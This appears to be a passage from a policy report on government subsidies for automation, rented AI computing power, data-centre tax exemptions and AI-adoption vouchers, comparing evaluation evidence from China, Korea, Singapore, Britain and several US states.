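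Beraja and Zorzi estimate that slowing automation would raise welfare by 4 per cent, and they find that the gains are still important when the government provides generous social insurance. They do not recommend a permanent tax on automation, because the problem ends once displaced workers have moved to other jobs. Their case is weaker where those workers quickly find similar jobs, as may have happened in Dongguan during its labour shortage.

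Firms thus automate too little when they cannot borrow, and too much when their workers cannot. Both problems can exist in the same town, where a small workshop cannot finance a robot and a large factory replaces people who have no savings. A subsidy for every robot would speed up the factory's layoffs, and would help the workshop only if it could pay the rest of the price. Cheap loans for the workshop and income support for the factory's workers would address each problem separately.

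A tax on all machinery would be hard to defend on these grounds, since American and Finnish manufacturers hired more production workers when machinery became cheaper. The models apply to machines that take over workers' tasks, and tax officials would have to tell these apart from other machines. Some governments already treat types of equipment differently, and Beraja and Zorzi cite South Korea's reduced credit as an example. But that credit was not limited to robots, so cutting it also raised the cost of machines that may have created jobs.

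## Public subsidies for computing power

AI developers need large numbers of specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which run in data centres. Few small firms own them, so most rent time on someone else's. To subsidise this computing power, Chinese cities refund part of the rent, India and several Western governments offer cheap or free time on shared machines, and most US states waive sales tax on the servers that data centres buy. Evaluators have studied only the US tax exemptions in any depth, and their estimates of the share of investment that the exemptions caused range from 30 to 90 per cent.

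### Vouchers for rented processors

A Chinese computing voucher (*suanli quan*) covers part of a firm's bill for rented processors. The table gives the terms set by Beijing's economy and information technology bureau (2026), the Beijing E-Town development zone (2026), Shanghai's economy and information technology commission (2025) and Shenzhen's science and technology innovation bureau (2026).

| Place | Share of the rent | Most a firm can get | Who claims the money |
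|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 10 to 50%, by type of project | 300,000 to 30 million yuan | Usually the renter |
| Beijing E-Town | 30% | 20 million yuan a year | The renter |
| Shanghai | Up to 30%; up to 100% for a year for some young, small firms | Varies | The renter or the supplier |
| Shenzhen | Up to 50%; 60% for start-ups | 10 million yuan | The supplier |

Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (more than $80 million) for these vouchers in 2025, and E-Town budgets 100 million a year. In Shenzhen the supplier accepts the voucher as part payment and then claims the money from the city, so a start-up never has to pay the full price. Beijing refunds the renter afterwards, as Dongguan did with robots, which is less useful to a firm short of cash.

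The cities check carefully that the computing took place. All four also require the supplier to be unrelated to the renter, because a firm could otherwise pay inflated rent to a sister company and claim a voucher for it. In its 2026 application notice, Shanghai asks for a log of every training job, with the processor type and the start and end times to the second. The sample form shows a firm that rented 128 processors for 90 days and used 88 per cent of the time it paid for.

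These checks cannot show whether a firm would have rented the processors without the subsidy. Beijing's 2026 vouchers cover computing that suppliers delivered between September 2025 and March 2026 under contracts the applicants had already signed. Some firms may have signed because they expected a voucher, but many must have needed the processors regardless. Italy's subsidised loan scheme withdrew support from firms that had planned their investment before applying, to avoid paying for purchases that firms would have made anyway.

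Some of the money also pays firms to move. *Beware the Race to Attract Firms with Computing Power* (2026), an article in the state-run weekly Liaowang, describes a software company from Jiangsu province that set up a joint venture in Shanghai because of the city's computing policies. One southern city offered each firm up to 10 million yuan a year, ten times the limit in a north-eastern provincial capital. The article warns that cities are copying one another without enough local demand. A firm that moves between cities adds to investment in its new city without raising the national total.

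There appears to be no published evaluation of any city's vouchers. The Jiangxi Development and Reform Commission's voucher rules, in force since August 2026, require a review of results every year. Cities introduced vouchers at different times and on different terms, and the same kind of variation made the studies of robot subsidies possible.

### Shared public machines

India's cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) for the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a little under half for computing. The government asks private data centres to bid, then pays up to 40 per cent of approved users' bills. By late 2025 it had contracted for about 38,000 processors and advertised an average price of 65 rupees (roughly $0.75) an hour.

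By October 2025 the European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories", which combine public supercomputers with support for start-ups. Small firms can apply for free computing time. The European Commission announced a 20 billion euro fund in February 2025 for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced processors each. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has led a pilot since January 2024 that gives researchers computing time contributed by federal agencies and technology companies. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol with about 5,400 processors, in 2025, and plans to expand its public research computing twentyfold by 2030.

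No study of these programs seems to have compared their users with similar groups that went without. Researchers could compare successful applicants with rejected ones, as Hirvonen and colleagues did in Finland, because free computing attracts more applicants than the machines can serve. They would have to measure research results or new products, because university groups that get computing time seldom sell anything.

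### What Virginia gives up

US state exemptions are older and much larger. Virginia has the biggest concentration of data centres in the world, and since 2010 it has let their owners and tenants buy servers, cooling equipment and generators without paying sales tax. To qualify, an operator normally has to invest $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission, found that the exemption saved companies $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The saving had doubled to $1.9 billion by 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), which relies on the companies' own figures.

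Most data centre jobs come during construction. At the peak, about 1,500 people work on a typical 250,000-square-foot building, which takes 12 to 18 months to finish. Once it opens, it employs about 50 people, half of them contractors. Some distribution centres employ almost eight times as many people in the same floor space.

JLARC credits the whole industry with 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, including those at suppliers and in shops where workers spend their pay. Construction accounts for 59,000 of them, so the state would lose most of the jobs if companies stopped building, even if every existing data centre stayed open. Local governments do better, because they tax the equipment. Data centres supplied 31 per cent of local tax revenue in Loudoun County, which has about half of the state's industry.

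JLARC estimates that Virginia gets back 48 cents in other taxes for each dollar of the exemption, slightly more than the 41 cents it gets back from its average business incentive. It also estimates that each $1 million of the exemption adds 84 jobs, or about $12,000 per job. Both estimates depend on how many data centres would have come to the state without the exemption.

### Where the 90 per cent came from

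Virginia's tax department assumes that 90 per cent of data-centre investment would have gone elsewhere without the tax exemption. That figure comes from JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), which calculated that the exemption was worth 21 per cent of the data centres' operating costs over 20 years. The study then looked up that percentage on a general scale, which an economist had built from nationwide research on business incentives, and concluded that the exemption caused "up to 90 percent" of the activity. The method considers only costs and leaves out power, land, fibre-optic cables and nearness to customers. JLARC also warned that nobody can verify executives' motives.

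Georgia used the 90 per cent figure in a 2022 study of its own exemption because too few companies had claimed the exemption to allow a better estimate. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, used state records on 34 data centres and a national database of sites to build a statistical model that accounts for competing exemptions in neighbouring states. They estimated that the exemption had caused only 30 per cent of Georgia's data-centre construction.

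The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), a summary of the same study, reports that the state gave up $474.2 million in fiscal 2025 and got back $41.5 million, or about 9 cents per dollar. The exemption created 8,505 construction jobs and 1,641 in operations, at a net cost to the state of about $42,600 each. That is three and a half times JLARC's figure, mostly because of a threefold difference in the share of activity credited to the exemption.

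Georgia's auditors first published job figures that were more than three times too high (Georgia Public Broadcasting, 2026). Their original figure of 28,350 construction jobs was the total for all data centres. Thirty per cent of that is exactly 8,505, so the auditors had evidently forgotten to apply the 30 per cent estimate.

The corrected summary overstates the cost, however. If 30 per cent of the data centres would not have come without the exemption, Georgia would never have collected sales tax on their servers. It lost only the tax on the other 70 per cent, about $332 million, which lowers the net cost to roughly $28,600 per job. Most of these jobs last only until construction ends.

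Whether Virginia's exemption pays for itself depends on how much of the investment would have come without it. The state's tax department estimates that the investments of 2024 and 2025 will bring state and local governments $5.3 billion in taxes over five years, against $3.2 billion in exemptions, for a net gain of $2.1 billion. Without the exemption, Virginia would have collected all the usual taxes, including sales tax, from the data centres that came anyway. If those were 10 per cent of the total, it would have received about $0.9 billion, so the exemption left it $1.3 billion better off. If they were 70 per cent, as in Georgia, it would have received $6 billion, so the exemption left it $3.9 billion worse off. The exemption pays for itself only if it caused at least about three-quarters of the investment.

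Georgia's estimate may not apply to Virginia. Data-centre companies told JLARC that the exemption was a key factor in choosing a site, and the two main US markets without one, in California and northern New Jersey, are small given how close they are to big customers. But the companies have an interest in keeping the exemption, and northern Virginia's cables and customers would attract many of them even without it.

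### Additional for the state or for the country?

Virginia's exemption looks like a bargain by the test used for Italy's tax credits. Companies invested $48.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and saved $1.9 billion in tax, so the extra investment exceeds the public cost if only 4 per cent of the total would not have happened without the exemption. Even at Georgia's 30 per cent, each dollar of lost tax would yield about $7.50 of extra investment.

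The test is misleading here because little of the money stays in the state. About two-thirds of the spending goes on equipment, mostly from suppliers elsewhere, and only a fifth on construction. Investment can also be additional for one state without being additional for the United States, as when a company installs a server in Virginia instead of Ohio. At least 38 states offer tax breaks aimed at data centres, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). If each exemption mainly cancels out the others, the states together give up billions of dollars for investment that the country would have had anyway. None of the state evaluations estimates this national effect, and about a dozen states do not publish how much revenue they lose.

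Washington State's review found little effect even locally. Companies in the state's three most urban counties saved $42.4 million through the exemption between 2023 and 2026 and reported 53 permanent jobs, or $800,000 per job. They used the exemption only to refurbish existing data centres, so the legislative auditor recommended letting it expire.

In June 2026, after a long budget dispute, Virginia lawmakers kept the exemption but added a tax on data centres' electricity use, which Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) describes as unprecedented. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to WTOP (2026), so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million.

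### Jobs in the surrounding area

Counties that attract data centres were often already growing faster than others, so their later growth may not be due to the data centres. Studies of firms that buy robots have the same problem. Bahar and Wright (2026), in the May draft of *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, first compared counties that attracted data centres with weighted averages of counties that had no large data centre. By this comparison, the typical county with a data centre gained about 4,400 private-sector jobs within six years, about 500 of them in the information sector.

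Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarises the researchers' updated results, which compare places where companies built data centres with places where they announced one and cancelled it. Both groups had passed the same checks on land, power and cables. The new estimates imply only 100 to 200 more jobs in a typical county, no change in wages and a rise of 2 to 5 per cent in house prices. The new jobs figure seems to cover only data processing and telecommunications, so it is best compared with the earlier figure of 500. It is also less precise because there were only 52 cancelled projects, and some companies may have cancelled because the local economy was weakening.

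Other researchers, writing in Fortune (July 2026), compared counties before and after their first data centre with similar counties that had none. They estimated a long-run employment gain of about 3.5 per cent, with larger gains where suppliers and skilled workers were already present. Their method is closer to Bahar and Wright's first one, so it may have the same bias.

Tax breaks also seem to go mainly to the companies that need them least. Brookings reports that incentives amount to about 2 per cent of construction investment in counties where Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta built data centres for their own use, and 62 per cent where landlords built them to lease to other firms. The landlords' tax breaks are large enough to change decisions, but their buildings bring fewer jobs.

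### Who gains when processors are scarce

A subsidy for buyers can end up benefiting sellers. Suppose a city has 1,000 processors for rent, all in use, at 10 yuan an hour, and it offers every renter a 30 per cent voucher. The voucher's effect depends on whether suppliers can add processors. The middle row assumes that suppliers offer 1 per cent more, and renters want 1 per cent less, for each 1 per cent rise in the price they face.

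| Supply of processors | Market price | Renter pays | Processors in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers can add as many as renters want | 10.00 | 7.00 | More, by an amount that depends on demand |
| Suppliers can add some | 11.95 | 8.37 | 1,195 |
| Suppliers can add none | 14.29 | 10.00 | 1,000 |

If the supply of computing power is fixed, subsidized renters bid the price up until they pay, after the subsidy, what they paid before. The whole subsidy then goes to the suppliers, and no extra computing takes place.

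China in 2025 was probably closer to the last two rows than the first. Tencent, one of its largest technology companies, spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital investment that year, less than it planned, because for a long time it could not buy enough GPUs, according to the China Securities Journal (2026). A voucher cannot make more chips available to a company in that position. Vouchers that raise rents may encourage suppliers to build more data centres later, but only if those suppliers can get processors.

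A voucher for a small group can move computing power to firms the city wants to help, although it adds none. Suppose there are still only 1,000 processors, and only start-ups, which together use 100 of them, qualify. With the same response to prices as before, the market price rises only to 10.43 yuan. Start-ups pay 7.30 and use 137 processors, while everyone else pays a little more than before and uses 863. This can be worthwhile if start-ups or university groups would do something more valuable with the computing power but cannot afford it, though the other users lose.

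Subsidies for the largest AI companies are hard to justify on these grounds. Companies already invest more than $100 billion a year in new US data-centre capacity, according to Bahar and Wright, and a single campus for Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta typically costs $500 million to $2 billion. Companies building on this scale would probably buy processors without a tax break, though the tax break may affect where they put them. University groups and small firms are more likely to go without processors, but lack of money is only one possible reason. A researcher who lacks the staff or data to train a large model gains little from free processors.

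India's tender limits how much of the subsidy suppliers can capture by raising prices, because the government fixes those prices in advance. If the fixed price is below what other customers would pay, suppliers have a reason to serve those customers first, and subsidized users may get a low price but a long wait. A publicly owned computer avoids this problem because the state decides who uses it. But when chips are scarce, a government that buys thousands of them leaves fewer for everyone else.

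Electricity can be the scarce input too. JLARC expects that, if unconstrained, demand for power in Virginia will double within ten years, mainly because of data centres. It estimates that a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's main utility, could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040. An exemption that draws more data centres into a region short of power therefore benefits power generators at the expense of other customers.

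The evidence on how data centres affect electricity prices is mixed so far. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, find that growth in data centres raised local employment and house prices, and later electricity prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), which compares whole states, suggests that data centres lowered residential electricity prices over time. Both can be true, because a large new customer helps cover the grid's fixed costs when there is spare capacity, but forces utilities to build more when there is not.

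### How processors differ from robots

Processors lose value faster than robots do. Data-centre operators typically replace their equipment every five years, though some now keep it longer. A 20 per cent subsidy on a $100,000 machine costs the state $4,000 per year of use if the machine lasts five years and $2,000 if it lasts ten. Virginia exempts replacement equipment from sales tax as well as the original purchase, so the owner of a typical data-centre building saves $9 million to $15.5 million at the start and saves again each time it replaces the servers. The full federal deduction that Congress made permanent in 2025 also applies to each new generation of servers.

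A voucher leaves even less behind, because the renter owns no hardware when it runs out. Any lasting benefit has to be a trained model, a product or a skill, so the number of processors a city has paid for is a poor measure of what its vouchers achieved. Vouchers are easier to withdraw than a tax exemption, because no building depends on them.

Robots change work in the factory that buys them, so evaluators can study jobs at the subsidised firm. Data centres, however, need few workers regardless of what they compute. A typical building in Virginia costs $250 million to $325 million and employs about 50 people, which is at least $5 million of investment per job. If AI displaces workers or helps firms grow, the effects will appear at the firms that use it, often in another state or country, so an evaluation of the data centre would miss them.

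Chinese cities also favour domestic chips, much as they favoured local robots. Shanghai offers up to 10 per cent of the cost of building "self-reliant" computing facilities, which in practice points to Chinese chips, and Beijing refuses vouchers for equipment that national authorities have warned against. Shanghai's preference is weaker for rentals, where its sample audit form lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B. Favouring domestic suppliers may be more useful for chips than it was for robots, because a country that cannot buy enough foreign chips has a reason to pay for learning to make its own. Nobody seems to have tested whether the vouchers speed up that learning.

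## Subsidies for firms that adopt AI

Cheap processors mainly help firms that build or run their own AI models. Most firms buy AI as finished software, and some governments pay part of the price, along with the cost of setting it up. Evaluators in South Korea and Singapore report higher sales at firms that received such grants. But growing firms are more likely to apply for them, and studies of Korean firms differ on whether AI has raised productivity.

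### South Korea's AI vouchers

Since 2020 South Korea's science ministry has given selected firms vouchers to buy AI products from registered suppliers. The supplier claims the money from a state agency, so the buyer never has to pay the full price. According to the OECD's *Korea's AI Voucher Programme*, the state pays up to 80 per cent of a project's cost for small firms and 70 per cent for mid-sized ones, usually up to 200 million won (about $138,500). Firms can count contributions in kind towards their share, so a small firm may pay only 2 to 5 per cent in cash, or 5 million to 12.5 million won (roughly $3,500 to $8,700) on a project of 250 million won.

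| Year | Budget for AI vouchers (billion won) | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 59.9 | 225 |
| 2021 | 56.0 | 207 |
| 2022 | 98.0 | 350 |
| 2023 | 70.0 | 251 |
| 2025 | 27.6 | About 130 |
| 2026 | 25.2 | 130 |

The government cut the budget after 2022, partly because it judged that the vouchers had already created a market. The number of registered suppliers had grown from 553 to more than 2,000. In 2026 the government combined the vouchers with similar ones for data and cloud services, in a program worth 62.5 billion won. According to Guava News' *MSIT Hosts AI Integrated Voucher Project Briefing, Allocates 62.5 Billion KRW* (2026), 26 billion won of this will go to 20 large projects, or about $900,000 each.

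The Gyeonggi Research Institute, a provincial think tank, used difference-in-differences to compare voucher recipients with other firms that had their own research laboratories. Recipients' employment grew about 6 percentage points more and their sales about 30 per cent more, mostly in services. The gains lasted at least three years.

The average project cost the state about 275 million won. The sales figure is probably too high, because officials chose firms partly for their readiness and commitment to digital upgrading, and such firms may well have been about to grow anyway. The OECD argues that the long run of data reduces this problem, but past records cannot show what a firm was planning when it applied. The OECD also dates the study to 2023 but describes data that run to 2024, so at least one of these details must be wrong.

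The agency that runs the program reports even larger gains, with productivity up by 38 to 45 per cent, but it did not use a comparison group. It also counts 864 new jobs by 2023. Even if the vouchers created all of them, that is fewer than one job per project, at a cost of about 330 million won ($228,000) per job.

Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group, as they did in Finland, and there should be plenty of them. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reports that 4,699 firms applied for data vouchers in 2025, about ten for each place.

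### Grants in Singapore and targets in China

Singapore's main software grant, the Productivity Solutions Grant, pays half the price of products on an approved list. It paid 70 per cent before the pandemic and 80 per cent during it. The wider program that includes the grant reached about 88,000 of the country's roughly 300,000 smaller firms between 2017 and 2024, according to the OECD's *Singapore SME digitalisation support programme*.

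In *Impact Evaluation of SMEs Go Digital Programme* (2023), Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry compared firms that received the programme's grant with firms that did not, and larger grants with smaller ones, from 2017 to 2020. A grant of average size raised value added per worker by 3.0 per cent, revenue by 2.2 per cent and employment by 1.0 per cent. Firms with revenue below S$1 million gained most, with a 6.4 per cent rise in value added per worker. Software made for one industry, such as ordering systems for restaurants, raised value added per worker by 4.0 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for general office software.

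These effects are more believable than the Korean ones, but they come from an unusual time. Three-quarters of the recipients first got the grant in 2020, when restaurants and shops needed online ordering to stay open, and the data end that year. Recipients were also less productive than other firms in the year before the grant. Some of them may have been recovering from a bad year, and the estimate would include that recovery as an effect of the software.

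*Impact Evaluation of Enterprise Singapore's Enterprise Development Grant* (2026), the ministry's study of a broader grant for upgrading businesses, reports similar yearly gains of 1.9 per cent in revenue and 1.6 per cent in value added. Neither study is about AI. Firms can now use the software grant for generative AI tools, and by May 2025 a separate scheme had helped more than 200 firms develop their own. The OECD found no evaluation of the newer schemes. Japan has also renamed its software subsidy to give priority to AI, according to the OECD database entry *Digitalization & AI Introduction Subsidy 2026* (2026).

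China's central government launched its AI Plus initiative in August 2025, aiming for more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. As with Made in China 2025, local governments supply much of the money, for example through computing vouchers. Reaching the target would not show that the subsidies worked, just as reaching the robot target did not.

### Britain's voucher for 100,000 firms

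In January 2022 the British government opened Help to Grow: Digital, a scheme with a planned budget of £296 million. It paid half the price of approved software for a year, up to £5,000, and aimed to reach 100,000 small and medium-sized firms by 2025. The government stopped taking applications after little more than a year. RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023), the official assessment, reports 1,507 applications, 1,377 vouchers issued and 830 used.

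The business minister, Kevin Hollinrake (2024), later gave the final cost as £19.8 million, correcting an earlier estimate of £31.4 million. If every firm that used a voucher had received the full £5,000, the discounts would have cost £4.2 million, so at least £15.6 million went on other things. The state spent almost £24,000 for each voucher used.

Few firms had heard of the scheme, and it offered little choice to those that had. It covered 37 products for accounting, online sales and customer records, whereas Singapore subsidises more than 450. People who had worked with the scheme told the evaluators that officials had been cautious because of fraud in pandemic support programs, and had prioritised checking suppliers over offering more products. The government had also planned one-to-one advice but closed the scheme before offering any.

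The vouchers that firms did use went largely to those that needed the least help. Many already knew which software they wanted, and some had been using a free version of it. Even so, 75 per cent of the 106 firms that answered a follow-up survey said they would not have bought the software without the voucher. The response rate was only 9 per cent. If the same share held for all 830, each extra purchase cost the state about £32,000.

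In the survey, about 60 per cent of firms reported saving time, but only 10 per cent reported lower unit costs and 73 per cent reported no change. RSM had planned to compare users with similar firms but dropped the comparison when the scheme closed, so there is no estimate of the scheme's effect on productivity.

### Singapore's credit and the false claims

From 2011 to 2018, Singapore's Productivity and Innovation Credit let firms deduct 400 per cent of what they spent on automation equipment, software, training and similar items. At the company tax rate of 17 per cent, spending S$100,000 cut a firm's tax bill by S$68,000 instead of the usual S$17,000. Firms could choose cash rather than the deduction, which suited small firms that owed little tax.

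By January 2017, 148,000 businesses had received the credit, at an average cost of S$1.1 billion a year, according to a report by the Estimates Committee of the Parliament of Singapore. The tax authority had received 313,000 claims for cash and audited the 98,000 that looked riskiest.

| Result of audit | Claims |
|---|---|
| Refused before payment | About 63,000 |
| Paid, then reclaimed | 3,300 |
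| Genuine | 29,400 |
| Still under review | 2,300 |

A fifth of all cash claims were refused. Wrongful claims were probably less common among the other 215,000, because the authority had already picked out the suspicious claims, but the rest had passed only automatic checks. Some firms that claimed wrongly had misunderstood the rules rather than committed fraud. The authority had successfully prosecuted only 13 cases by 2017.

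The finance ministry told the committee that the credit was ending because it had largely met its aim of getting firms interested in productivity, and that more targeted help should follow. Abuse was not the official reason. The ministry cited a survey in which about 90 per cent of smaller firms had taken steps to raise productivity, but this does not show that the steps worked or that the credit prompted them. A commentary in the Malay Mail (2015) called the effect on productivity "muted" because national productivity had fallen in 2014. That fall is no better as evidence, since national productivity depends on much besides one tax credit.

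Claims for software and training are easier to fake than claims for a robot, which an inspector can see. Britain's strict list prevented fraud but also excluded most firms. Singapore's open credit reached a great many firms and attracted tens of thousands of bad claims. Singapore's later grants, which cover a long list of approved products, are a workable compromise.

### What AI has done in Korean firms

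Korea's statistics office has asked firms with at least 50 workers about AI every year since 2017, so researchers can study adoption directly. The share using or developing it rose from 1.4 per cent in 2017 to 6.4 per cent in 2023. The firms that use or develop AI are large and employed 23 per cent of the workers in the survey.

Park and Shin matched firms that had adopted AI with similar firms that had not. Adopters employed more people and had higher labour productivity, but their labour share was lower. As with robots, the new jobs were temporary at first. Firms that adopted robots, with or without AI, had no productivity gain.

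Nam (2025), an economist at the Bank of Korea, used the same survey in *How many Years Does It Take for AI Adopting Firms to Realize Productivity Effects?* and reached a different conclusion. Value added per worker was 35 per cent higher at firms with AI than at others, but the gap was no longer statistically significant after Nam adjusted for size, age, industry and assets. Nam then followed firms before and after they adopted AI and found no significant change in productivity for up to five years.

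Nam's before-and-after comparison is the better test, because firms that adopt AI differ from others in ways that matching can miss. Nam reviews two other studies of the same survey, one limited to manufacturers, that also found no significant effect on labour productivity. These results don't rule out an effect, because AI may have improved a few tasks too small to show up in a whole firm's accounts. Nam also found that adopters increased research spending and entered new lines of business at first, but both effects faded within two or three years.

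The evidence on jobs also conflicts. In *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, Aum and Shin (2025) studied regions instead of firms from 2017 to 2019. They measured a region's exposure to AI by how fast it was spreading nationally in the industries that employed the region's workers. Employment fell in more exposed regions, mainly among women and in services outside IT.

| Change in employment per unit of exposure to AI | Points of population | Standard error |
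|---|---|---|
| All workers | −0.20 | 0.12 |
| Men | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Women | −0.12 | 0.05 |
| Some college or more | −2.03 | 0.51 |
| High school or less | +1.83 | 0.51 |

Employment fell ten times as much among college-educated workers as it did overall, because gains among less educated workers offset most of the loss. AI may have let employers replace graduates with cheaper staff. But the same pattern would appear in a region that graduates were leaving for other reasons, and three years is a short time to tell these explanations apart.

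Firms that adopt automation can gain workers while their region loses them, as Acemoglu and colleagues found with robots in France. Park and Shin measure the effect on adopting firms, and Aum and Shin come closer to measuring the effect on the region.

All of these data end by 2023, before most firms had used the chatbots and coding agents on sale in 2026. Evidence on newer tools comes from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, September 2026).

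A bottleneck could produce such a gap. Suppose each release takes 36 hours of coding and 64 hours of design, review and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, it takes 13 hours instead of 36, and the whole release takes 77 hours instead of 100. The team can then produce 30 per cent more releases, and speeding up the coding further would add little. A voucher that pays only for the coding tool does not shorten the other 64 hours.

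### How far AI resembles machinery

The most obvious difference is that a firm buys a machine once and keeps it for years, but usually rents AI software by the month. Accelerated depreciation does nothing for a subscription, because the firm already deducts the fee in the year it pays. A grant for a machine can also have lasting effects. Finland's grant winners were still larger than other firms eight years later. When a software voucher runs out, the firm has to pay full price, and a few British firms told RSM that this put them under financial pressure. The machinery record is therefore a poor guide to subsidised subscriptions, though it applies better to Korea's largest vouchers, which pay for custom systems at $900,000 each. For subscriptions, an evaluator should count the firms that still pay for the software a year after the subsidy ends.

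Borrowing matters less for the same reason. A small firm that could never finance a robot can usually afford a month of software and cancel it if it doesn't help. The larger expense is adapting the software, cleaning up data and training staff, none of which a bank can repossess. So firms that have trouble borrowing may be able to buy AI tools but lack the money to make them useful. The lesson from machinery about paying subsidies before the purchase still holds.

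Past subsidies for machinery are a good guide to how AI subsidies affect reorganisation. Italy's credits increased firms' machinery but did not raise total factor productivity in most groups of firms, and Nam's results suggest something similar for AI. Firms in Britain asked for one-to-one advice as well as the discount. A Japanese program offered small firms at most 500,000 yen (about 3,800 euros). Researchers writing on VoxEU suggest that the advice applicants got while drafting their business plans may have helped more than the money.

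The effect of training on productivity is less certain. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (2021) found that labour productivity rose by 2.2 per cent over two years when employers sponsored training for an extra tenth of their local workers. Italy's training credit did not raise productivity. Firms that pay for training may be better managed to begin with, which would make the Singapore figure too high.

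Evidence from past subsidies is least useful for predicting which workers AI will affect. Ordinary factory machines need operators, whereas AI software mostly does office work. The computers that Tuzel and Zhang studied may be a closer precedent, since subsidies for them favoured skilled workers over routine ones, and in Finland IT, unlike machinery, was associated with more graduates. But Aum and Shin found losses among the college-educated, so even the evidence on computers may be misleading. The reasoning about scale still applies, because a firm keeps its staff only if its sales grow enough.

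AI is also spreading without much help. The G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) reports that adoption rose in every G7 country between 2023 and 2025. In Singapore, 73.8 per cent of workers in a 2025 survey used AI at work, according to Tech Edition's *Singapore expands SME AI and cybersecurity support under Digital Enterprise Blueprint*. Robot use in China also grew before most subsidies began, so growth in AI use after a subsidy starts may not be a result of the subsidy.

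Suppose a voucher pays half of a 1,000-euro AI subscription and 100 firms claim it. If 80 of them would have subscribed anyway, the state spends 50,000 euros on 20 extra subscriptions, or 2,500 euros each. If a year later 90 of the 100 claimants would have subscribed anyway, each extra subscription costs the state 5,000 euros, five times its price. The faster firms adopt AI on their own, the sooner a general voucher mostly pays for subscriptions they would have bought anyway, and the stronger the case for limiting it to firms that have not started using AI or to work they would not otherwise pay for.
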